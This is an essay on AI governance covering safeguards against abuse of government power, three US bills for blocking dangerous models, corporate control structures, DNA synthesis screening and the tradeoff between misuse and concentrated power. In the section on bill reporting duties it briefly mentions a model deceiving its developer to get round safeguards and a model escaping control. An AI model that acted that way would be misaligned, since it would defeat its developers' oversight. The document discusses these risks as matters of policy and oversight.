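#### What each safeguard would have changed

More precise criteria might have made the most difference. Any company that updates a closed model can influence it, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost every leading AI supplier and let the Pentagon choose which to exclude. If the law had required evidence that a supplier had tampered with its product or planned to, the Pentagon would have found the designation much harder to defend.

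Hegseth and Trump gave their reasons publicly and in hostile terms, which helped Anthropic argue that they were punishing it for speaking out. A rule requiring notice would therefore have added little here. It would matter more if an official quietly stopped renewing a critic's contracts.

Court review only partly worked. Anthropic won one case and lost the other, and the appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's announcement. An expiry date would have helped during the wait. A 90-day limit, for instance, would have required the Pentagon to justify the designation again at least twice before the September ruling. But the same officials would have decided whether to renew the designation, so they probably would have renewed it.

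Requiring a second signature would also have achieved little if the president could dismiss the signer. Approval from a judge or a congressional committee would have been a stronger check, although Congress might have supported the Pentagon.

Records of the military's own use of AI models would have addressed the original disagreement. Neither Anthropic nor the public can easily find out whether soldiers or intelligence officers use a model on classified systems to monitor Americans. If those systems kept complete logs that judges or congressional investigators with security clearance could inspect, the public would not have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances or a supplier's contract.

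Guaranteed access to AI could help investigators, who would need capable AI of their own to search millions of logged requests for signs of illegal surveillance. It would not have saved Anthropic's contract, because it doesn't require a government to buy anything.

#### Whether a company's policy is a legitimate check

A supplier's usage policy can preserve some of the restraint that disappears when AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants. Anthropic's two exceptions concerned surveillance and the use of force, the powers a leader attempting a coup would most need. The company also stated its limits openly, and it could only refuse to sell its product, not force the government to do anything.

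But no voter chose Anthropic's limits, and the company can change them whenever it likes. A less scrupulous supplier could use the same freedom to demand favours or to cut off a government whose policies it disliked. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a September letter to the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). The letter is about the safety of AI products, but the argument also applies to military use.

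If a company openly refuses to supply a model before the contract begins, the government can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did. But secretly changing or disabling a model that soldiers already depend on would give the company power over the state, and the appeals court's concern about Anthropic's influence is more persuasive in that case. A government could guard against this without excluding the company, by requiring its own approval for every update.

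The Pentagon's quick agreement with OpenAI also shows that one company's refusal is a weak check. If Congress wrote the same two limits into law, they would bind every supplier and every military user, and voters could hold someone responsible for them.

### Three bills for blocking dangerous models

Members of Congress have proposed rules for a different government power, the power to stop a company from releasing or using a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

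The bills are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The table's account of the FRONTIER Act's blocking power comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which Trahan's office published in July. She has revised the act since then.

| Bill | Who may block a model | On what grounds | Appeal |
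|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The commerce secretary | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", or a preliminary one for a temporary order | A fast administrative hearing, then the federal courts in Washington |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | A developer needs approval before release | Hashim and colleagues mention none |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or there is an emergency | The sponsors promise "due process" |

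#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version sets out how the government would have to justify a block. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve a weapon, certain crimes committed by the AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

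The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A final order would require a full written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on their use.

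These rules would have had a limited effect on the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had to explain the danger and defend the order at a hearing, but the expiry date would have made no difference because the controls lasted only 18 days.

The July version would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like Lutnick's, because his letter cited a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence might use the models. An official could avoid the hearing by citing that reason again or by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress would have to limit those other powers too to close this gap.

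The bill does more to stop a company from keeping a dangerous model for itself than to limit the government. An emergency order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so officials could not restrict a model because of the military's lawful use of it. The commerce secretary, who issues the emergency orders, would also appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the auditors.

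Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also drops the July version's ban on new state rules on the same subjects. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the revised version would guarantee independent evaluators access inside AI companies and add penalties for near misses.

#### Licensing under the MONITOR Act

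When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a licence protects against misuse better than an emergency order, because someone checks the model while it can still be withheld.

But licensing makes it easier for a government to abuse its power. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials have to act and give reasons if they want to stop a release, whereas under a licensing system they can stop it by doing nothing. An agency could approve a friendly company's application in a week and leave a critic's unanswered for months, without making a decision that a court could overturn.

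A deadline for each decision would help, as would a right to challenge delays in court. The law could also make approval automatic if officials missed the deadline, but then an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, published rules would be an improvement on secret ones. By early September, critics had sued federal agencies over that approach. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes complaints that the agencies had disclosed very little about how they test models.

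#### Embedded evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The other two bills rely on independent organisations. Government evaluators would be harder for a company to influence than auditors it pays, and could notice early if executives were building a secret lead. But they would also give the government detailed knowledge about every leading company's unreleased models, and independent organisations might not pass that knowledge on.

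The bill would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research. This would directly slow the growth of the gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's. But it would give officials considerable power to choose which company leads, unless they had to apply the same limits to every company.

According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that this standard is a matter of judgement and leaves unclear what evidence would be enough. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.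 The secretary might therefore have the power to stop a model before the standards for judging it were ready.

#### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would bind the government more tightly. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the grounds would be a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

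Requiring a judge to approve the block beforehand is a stronger safeguard than having one review it afterwards, when the company may already have lost its customers. Judges can also act within hours in an emergency. But the government would have to prove the danger before the harm occurred, often with uncertain evidence from a few tests. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

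Anthropic would benefit from that, and Neely points out that companies tend to write rules they can satisfy. The draft would also override some state AI laws. That would remove another check, since a state can act when the federal government is too close to a company.

### Limits inside a company

A company's own structure can also restrain the people who run it. Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the trustees may not hold Anthropic shares directly. But on almost every other question, one share held by a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. Fortune describes the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026).

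Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. This protects the company from investors who want it to release a dangerous model sooner, but also removes a possible check on the founders. The founders keep their special vote until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but can do so without losing that vote.

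The Trust is a real check on the chief executive because the directors it elects can dismiss him. The Trust itself is less accountable to outsiders. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The new filing also allows amendments. If the same rule still applies, outside shareholders would need the founders' consent to weaken the Trust, because no majority would be possible without it.

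Legal authority over a chief executive may not be enough, because a board also needs the support of staff and investors to enforce its decisions. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

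Staff support could matter less as AI does more of the work. If a company could run on AI systems that obeyed its chief executive, the staff and trustees might be unable to stop him. Directors would also need to know what was happening. A Trust that can replace the board but can't inspect logs of how executives use unreleased models might learn of a problem too late.

### When the controller refuses to obey

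All these limits depend partly on the controller's consent. Courts rely on officials, police officers and banks to carry out their orders, and a government with enough loyal AI systems could do without these people. Technical limits have a similar weakness, because a controller that owns the data centre might copy the weights, replace the locked hardware or train another model. The checks and balances on a single AGI project have the same problem.

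This objection is strongest against a controller that already has overwhelming power. But nobody starts with that much power, and other people can still stop plotters who are trying to gain it. Dividing control lengthens the period in which plotters can be stopped, because they have to win over or get around more people. Better monitoring of the controller makes discovery more likely in each month of that period.

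Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 10% chance each month of discovering a plot that takes a year to prepare. The chance that it stays secret is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If better records raise the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance of secrecy falls to about 7%. But if AI shortens the preparations to two months, the plot has a 64% chance of staying secret even with the better records. Safeguards therefore need to become stronger as AI speeds up what a small group can do.

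Discovery also helps only if someone is able and willing to act on it. A rival company with comparable models, a state government or an ally might resist where a court could not, which is a reason to value the competing companies and independent laboratories that a centralised project would replace. Those resisting would only have to make the controller's success doubtful enough that the people it still depended on refused to take part.

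Current proposals for early detection mainly target dangers other than misuse by the people who control a model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report four kinds of critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that three of them don't require any harm to have occurred: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards. A chief executive with authorised access who used an obedient model to gain political power would trigger none of the three. Auditors could look for this if they also received logs of what senior staff asked the models to do.

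The White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors could find a company's hidden loyalties or secret projects. They would protect less against the White House itself, unless they could also report to Congress, the courts or the public.

### A state that is too weak

A state can also have too little power to protect its citizens. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which freedom survives between a state that dominates society and one too weak to enforce the law. The state and society have to keep up with each other, so a free society needs both a capable government and citizens who can restrain it.

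Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use AGI for surveillance and control on a scale that was never practical before. Or companies, criminals and other private groups could become too capable for the government to govern, and people might stop seeing the government as legitimate. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how likely either outcome is.

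The argument counts against judging safeguards only by how much they restrain the state, because safeguards that protect citizens from their government can leave them less safe from everyone else. If officials needed a hearing, a court order and several signatures before closing a terrorist's account, the terrorist might get the help they wanted from the AI first. A private company could also use repeated appeals to keep operating a dangerous model.

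Some safeguards slow the government much less than others. Records and published criteria don't delay an urgent decision at all, and a temporary order can take effect before the hearing. Prior approval is better suited to decisions that officials can make slowly but citizens may find hard to reverse, such as giving an army AI systems that obey one commander.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier also examine how AI could replace the judgement of individual officials within government, reorganise agencies and change how citizens influence decisions. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and adaptable regulations. Those institutions would need capable AI as well as legal authority. If an agency can make a million decisions a day with AI while the court that reviews them relies on a few clerks, the right to appeal will protect very few people.

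## Which measures reduce misuse without concentrating power?

Some measures against misuse need few safeguards, because they give hardly anyone new power over other people. A hospital that repairs its software becomes harder to hack, and nobody gains the ability to cut off anyone's AI. Four questions help to identify such bridging measures, which lower misuse or power concentration without raising the other:

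- Who gains discretion, meaning the power to decide individual cases?
- How many people do those decisions affect?
- Can somebody else withdraw the power, and what would remain afterwards?
- What could the controller do with it after turning hostile?

Even if an honest agency keeps a register of AI users, hostile officials could later take over the agency and copy the register before Congress repeals the law that allows it. By contrast, a hostile official in charge of a mask stockpile could withhold masks from a city, but couldn't use them to find or silence a critic.

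### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs its genetic sequence, which is often available online, and DNA made to match it. The Institute for Progress's guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) notes that synthesising the poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002, and that the materials would cost less than $1,000 today. The institute and its partners assessed more than 200 other points where a policy could interrupt a biological attack, such as pipette sales. None looked as promising as DNA orders, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA.

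Suppliers that screen orders check both the requested sequence and the customer. Software compares short stretches of the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff or software also look at the customer's publications and employer, and check whether the customer is on a sanctions list. If something looks wrong, the supplier can ask for an explanation, refuse the order or report it. Screening works whichever AI model advised the customer, including an open model whose refusals have been removed.

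Many companies voluntarily screen orders for synthetic DNA, but ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, using a screener verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions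 for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt from screening requirements tied to federal funding, so those requirements are unlikely to cover a terrorist. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market. Senator Cotton's office lists several DNA manufacturers among the supporters of the Senate bill, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support the bill, since they already pay for checks that some competitors skip.

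#### Gaps in the screening

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the November policy but warned that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Better software could narrow the gap Esvelt describes. SecureDNA, a free system on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools, flags matches as short as 30 base pairs.

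Screening doesn't have to cover every supplier to be useful. IFP compares it with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one in the cities that introduced it, but thieves couldn't tell which, so car theft fell sharply. In IFP's model of DNA screening, low coverage achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once 50–60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is 80%. The United States, China and the European Union have about 70% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, so even perfect compliance in all three would fall slightly short of that target.

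The comparison with LoJack holds only if attackers don't know which suppliers screen orders. But the US health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. IFP warns that such a list would show attackers which companies to avoid. A law that covered every supplier would largely solve this problem within the United States.

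#### The records that screening creates

Cryptography can keep a DNA order secret from the service that screens it. Suppose the service has a secret number *k* and stores each dangerous stretch *d* as *H*(*d*)ᵏ, where *H* turns DNA into a number. For each stretch *x* of an order, the supplier picks a random number *r* and sends *H*(*x*)ʳ. The service raises this to the power *k* and returns the result. The supplier removes *r* to get *H*(*x*)ᵏ and checks whether it is on the stored list. This arithmetic is infeasible to reverse, so the service never sees the order and the supplier can't read the list of dangerous sequences.

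But the supplier still knows who ordered what, and the November policy requires it to keep that information for eight years. Screeners also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A hostile government could use the records to find out which scientists were studying a pathogen it wanted to keep quiet about. It could also remove a supplier from the certified list. And it could punish a university it disliked, since one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution and cost it federal funding for up to five years.

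Those powers affect laboratories and DNA companies, a far smaller group than AI users, and they don't give the government a better model than anyone else has. DNA screening is therefore one of the safer candidates. It would be safer still if suppliers soon deleted records of orders that raised no concern, but investigators would then find it harder to trace someone who had split a dangerous order into innocent-looking pieces. A better compromise may be to let suppliers keep the records and require a court order to search them.

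Large suppliers could also influence the standards to keep out smaller ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) names such regulatory capture as one of the main policy challenges. Cheap tools for checking customers would help. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate.

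### Making attacks less damaging

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email provider can check the message for malicious links. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that a policy of denying people dangerous models relies on a single defence, which could fail if training became cheaper. To keep the policy working as AI spread, a government would need more and more control over what people build and publish.

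One alternative to measures that concentrate power is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues for adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI can do. With this approach, many organisations maintain their own defences, so no single one has to decide who may use AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took a similar position in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, air filtration and rapid vaccines. He argues that frightened people accept a powerful protector when attacks are easy, but can govern themselves when defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. However, people can't always tell in advance whether a technology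 will favour attack or defence. Tools for designing vaccines, for instance, may also help someone design a pathogen.

#### Cybersecurity

Defenders have already adapted to software that finds flaws far faster than people can. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed other software unexpected inputs until it fails. Attackers could download fuzzers too, but developers knew their own software better and could test it before release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when teenagers could shut down major websites.

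Getting the repairs to everyone is the slow part. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, many of which hadn't installed the fix. Removing a whole class of flaw takes longer. As Google wrote more of its Android operating system in programming languages that prevent memory errors, the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

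Secure software reduces both misuse and the risk of concentrated power. It protects hospitals from extortionists and dissidents' phones from governments that want to read them. If most important systems are hard to hack, a small group with exclusive access to the best hacking AI gains less from it. Even a hostile group in control can't easily use a repaired flaw against anyone, but a central agency that installed the repairs on everyone's machines could abuse that access. It is therefore better to fund hospitals and software maintainers to make the repairs themselves.

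#### Biology

Biological defences are slower. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. According to IFP, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Better preparation could shorten these delays. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days, but manufacturing and distributing billions of doses would take longer.

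Masks and cleaner indoor air can help before anyone has identified the pathogen, and once people have them, they give almost no one power over others. Disease monitoring needs more care. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak without identifying who is ill, whereas a contact-tracing app records whom each person has met. Singapore's government assured users that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for tracing infections, but disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

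Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience. A government can restrict an AI company with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies takes money and cooperation from many bodies. This is a serious weakness, since unfunded defences don't reduce misuse. Buterin doubted that defence alone would be enough if superintelligence arrived soon. In a 2025 essay, he suggested chips that would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to all industrial-scale chips or none, so the bodies could pause everyone's AI but couldn't single out a critic.

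### Using a short delay to prepare

Defences take time to build, which is an argument for slowing the spread of a dangerous capability even if nobody can stop it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that period, defenders know what is coming and can repair software, build up disease monitoring and stockpile equipment. Defenders-first release is one way to use the buffer. Toner would lengthen it with limited delays in releasing models, including open ones, and better forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.

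Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Tracking the world's largest training runs is aimed at the frontier, and remains feasible as long as such runs need enormous data centres. Stopping anyone from getting a model that can help a novice make smallpox is aimed at a fixed capability, and gets harder every year as costs fall. A permanent policy against misuse would eventually require monitoring ordinary computers.

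#### How fast cheaper models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model how the gap between rich and poor developers changes. They measure a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text. With *C* as the computing used in training, their formula is:

*L*(*C*) = 1070 *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ + 1.7

As *C* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so each further increase in computing improves the model less. Each year, better chips and algorithms together give every developer about 3.9 times as much effective computing for the same money. The leading developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, while the "meek" developer always spends $1,000.

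The leader and the meek developer start level. The gap in loss between them grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, the leader would be spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap would be less than half its peak. The timing is uncertain, because under an older estimate of how loss falls with computing, the gap peaks at about ten years instead of three.

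A fixed capability is hard to contain because, at the same growth rates, one that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $1.7 million in three years and $108,000 in five. Those figures assume training a model from scratch, which a criminal seldom needs to do because a well-funded company can publish an equivalent open model much sooner. AISI estimates from its tests that this takes four to seven months for hacking. Defenders therefore mostly have months to prepare for misuse, while vaccines and rebuilt software can take years.

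The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (fragments of text) had moved much closer to the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the data were poor. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models trained by trial and error or on AI-generated data, and developers now rely heavily on both methods.

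Even if the gap closes, that may happen too late to prevent power concentration. A terrorist needs a model that is good enough for one attack, which a cheaper model will eventually be, but a government or company competing for control needs to be better than its rivals. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in ability can decide a contest. They describe the period of greatest inequality as a "governance window", when trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely, but also when a small group can accumulate power. Cheaper models could later spread and end the protection against misuse, while a group that gained power during the window kept its advantage.

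#### Making sure the delay ends

An expiry date alone may not be enough. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a power that Congress had originally set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power repeatedly and let it lapse only in 2020. The American controls on exporting encryption software in the 1990s had no expiry date, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that removing most of them took court rulings and executive action.

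A more reliable rule would end the restriction after an event that the controller doesn't decide. For example, a limit on a hacking model could lapse once any public model reached the same score on a published test. The limit would also need a fixed final date, say nine months after the start, because a government could otherwise keep it in place indefinitely by banning open releases. Any extension should require a legislative vote and evidence of which defences remain unfinished. When the limit ends, the controller should delete the list of approved users and their identity records.

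These rules make a delay easier to reverse, but a hostile controller could still exploit its exclusive access while the delay lasts. A time-limited restriction alone is therefore not a bridging measure. It is more defensible if the controller must also limit its own use of the model, and if defenders complete repairs that outlast the restriction.

### The same tests for open and closed models

Governments could require every model above a capability threshold to pass the same safety tests before release, whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights. The rule would prevent closed developers from presenting private weights as proof of safety, and open developers from avoiding tests that their competitors had to take. OpenAI has called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

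The same test can give different results for closed and open models with the same dangerous knowledge. A closed model might pass because filters on the developer's servers block harmful requests, while an open model should fail if anyone can remove its safeguards. The fairest common standard is what an attacker could achieve with the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get a model to do within a given time.

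A model's risks can change after release. Goemans and colleagues describe how people improve finished models by giving them better tools or more computing for each question. In one case, an open model with four billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers had it combine many attempts at an answer. Nobody can recall an open model when testers discover such a method, so open models need a larger safety margin at release, even under a rule that treats open and closed models equally.

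The main objection is that whoever writes the test becomes a gatekeeper. An official could choose questions that a rival company's model was likely to fail, or set the threshold just above a friendly company's model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that passing an arbitrary review with unknown standards may depend on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety. Publishing the whole test would prevent some of this favouritism, but developers could then train their models on the questions, and some of the biology questions would be dangerous to publish.

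Using several testers reduces the problem. In September 2026, California passed laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Developers could then choose between auditors, although the state would still decide who could audit. A national system could publish the thresholds and methods, keep only the dangerous questions secret, and let a developer that failed an evaluation ask a different tester to repeat it. A hostile government would then have to corrupt several organisations, instead of one, to block a rival.

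Tests before release also miss models that a company keeps for its own use. If the same threshold applied to internal use, and testers had to publish a summary of each model's abilities, the public and competing companies would learn how large the company's lead was. This could reduce both misuse and the concentration of power, as long as the testers don't pass the model or its secrets to the government.

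### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Public disclosure helps reduce misuse mainly by warning defenders. If a company reports that criminals have used its model for a new kind of fraud, banks can prepare for it. The company has to leave out details that would help other criminals copy the method. Disclosure can also help prevent power concentration by revealing a secret model, an unusual contract with an army, or an executive's private access to AI without safeguards.

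Whistleblowers matter most when the people in charge don't want to disclose something. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects employees who report a serious danger to the public, but it mainly covers staff responsible for safety. Its definition of catastrophic risk also concerns mass casualties and large financial losses, so an engineer who discovered that the chief executive was using AI to manipulate an election might have to rely on other laws. A stronger law would cover all staff and contractors, and let them report abuses of power to legislators and courts.

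Whistleblower protection gives discretion to many people instead of one controller, and a hostile controller gains nothing from it. But exposure only gives other people the chance to act. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013. A court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and the programme ended that November. The United States also charged Snowden under the Espionage Act. A group close to taking control with AI might need much less time, and it could ignore the publicity if courts, soldiers and voters no longer had any power over it.

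### Which risks each measure lowers

The table assumes that each measure works reasonably well and has the safeguard in the last column.

| Measure | Misuse risk | Power-concentration risk | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| More secure software | Lower | Lower | Many organisations install their own repairs |
| Vaccines, masks and cleaner air | Lower | About the same | No official can withhold supplies from opponents |
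| DNA synthesis screening | Lower | About the same | Officials need a court order to search customer records |
| Temporary limit on a model | Lower for a time | Higher for a time | The limit ends without the controller's consent |
| Equal tests before release | Lower | About the same | Developers can choose between independent testers |
| Tests before internal use, with published results | Lower | Lower | Testers can't share the model with the government |
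| Whistleblower protection | Slightly lower | Lower | Courts or legislators can act on a report |

Secure software and tests of the models AI companies use internally reduce both misuse and the risk of concentrated power, because they also constrain powerful actors. Vaccines and DNA screening mostly protect against biological attacks, and a president or chief executive with an obedient AI workforce wouldn't need a biological attack to take control. These measures can therefore save many lives but barely reduce the risk of a coup.

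## What decides the choice where no measure serves both aims?

The table shows how the main measures affect misuse and the power of a home government, AI companies and foreign autocracies. "E" marks effects observed in AI or in a close precedent such as banking. "A" marks effects inferred from argument, including models and forecasts.

| Measure | Misuse | Home government's power | Companies' power | Foreign autocracies' power |
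|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting open weights | Lower for months (A) | Slightly higher (A) | Higher for closed developers (A) | Higher if users turn to their open models (A) |
| Selective access | Lower for months (E) | Higher (E) | Higher (A) | Lower for months (A) |
| Chip export controls | Little change (A) | Higher (E) | Higher at home (A) | Lower (E) |
| One national AI project | Lower (A) | Much higher (A) | Lower, unless a company captures it (A) | Unclear (A) |
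| Identity checks | Slightly lower (E) | Higher (E) | Slightly higher (A) | Slightly lower (A) |
| Monitoring of AI use | Lower (E) | Higher (E) | Higher (E) | Slightly lower (E) |
| Legal power to block models | Lower (A) | Higher (E) | Lower (A) | About the same (A) |
| DNA synthesis screening | Lower (A) | About the same (A) | About the same (A) | About the same (A) |
| More secure software | Lower (E) | Lower (A) | Lower (A) | Lower (A) |

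Most of the observed effects are modest. Partners in Project Glasswing repaired flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and one government letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours. The outcomes that matter most are an AI policy preventing a pandemic and a government making its rule permanent by controlling who may use AI. Nobody has observed either, so estimates of both rest on argument.

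Some measures, such as chip export controls, weaken one controller of AI and strengthen another. The choice then depends partly on which controller is more dangerous. Gupta and Reddie add that security rules focused on large data centres give the companies that own them more power to set the agenda.

### Four cases with no known bridging measure

DNA synthesis screening works because attackers have to place an order that somebody can check. Officials can publicly explain the reasons for it, a government can abandon it if it goes wrong, and it helps even if some suppliers don't take part. At least one of these advantages is missing in four kinds of case.

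#### A cheap, fast and hidden attack

Suppose a few people could make a pandemic virus at home within days, using ordinary materials. No supplier would see a suspicious order, and nobody would have time to produce a vaccine. Once the method had spread, the only way to stop every attack would be to watch what people did in private.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, adds that attackers can focus on whatever defenders have neglected, for instance by releasing two pandemics at once.

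Hacking fits this case less well. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model can carry out a complete attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it benefits from alarm about attacks, but the Hugging Face intrusion supports the finding. Even so, Hugging Face survived and could investigate the attack, whereas nobody can reverse the deaths a pandemic causes.

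#### Two things nobody can take back

When only one of two mistakes is permanent, a government can risk the other and correct it later. It can't do this if both are permanent. Nobody can recall published weights that turn out to help people make biological weapons. But if a government shuts down every independent developer to prevent this, and a later leader uses the government's AI monopoly to stay in power, that may be irreversible too.

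Delaying a model's release as a compromise helps only if testers can learn something in the meantime. Some dangers may appear only after thousands of people have modified the model.

#### A reason too dangerous to publish

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made with only glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have struggled to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, because telling them why would have spread the secret, and few would have listened without an explanation.

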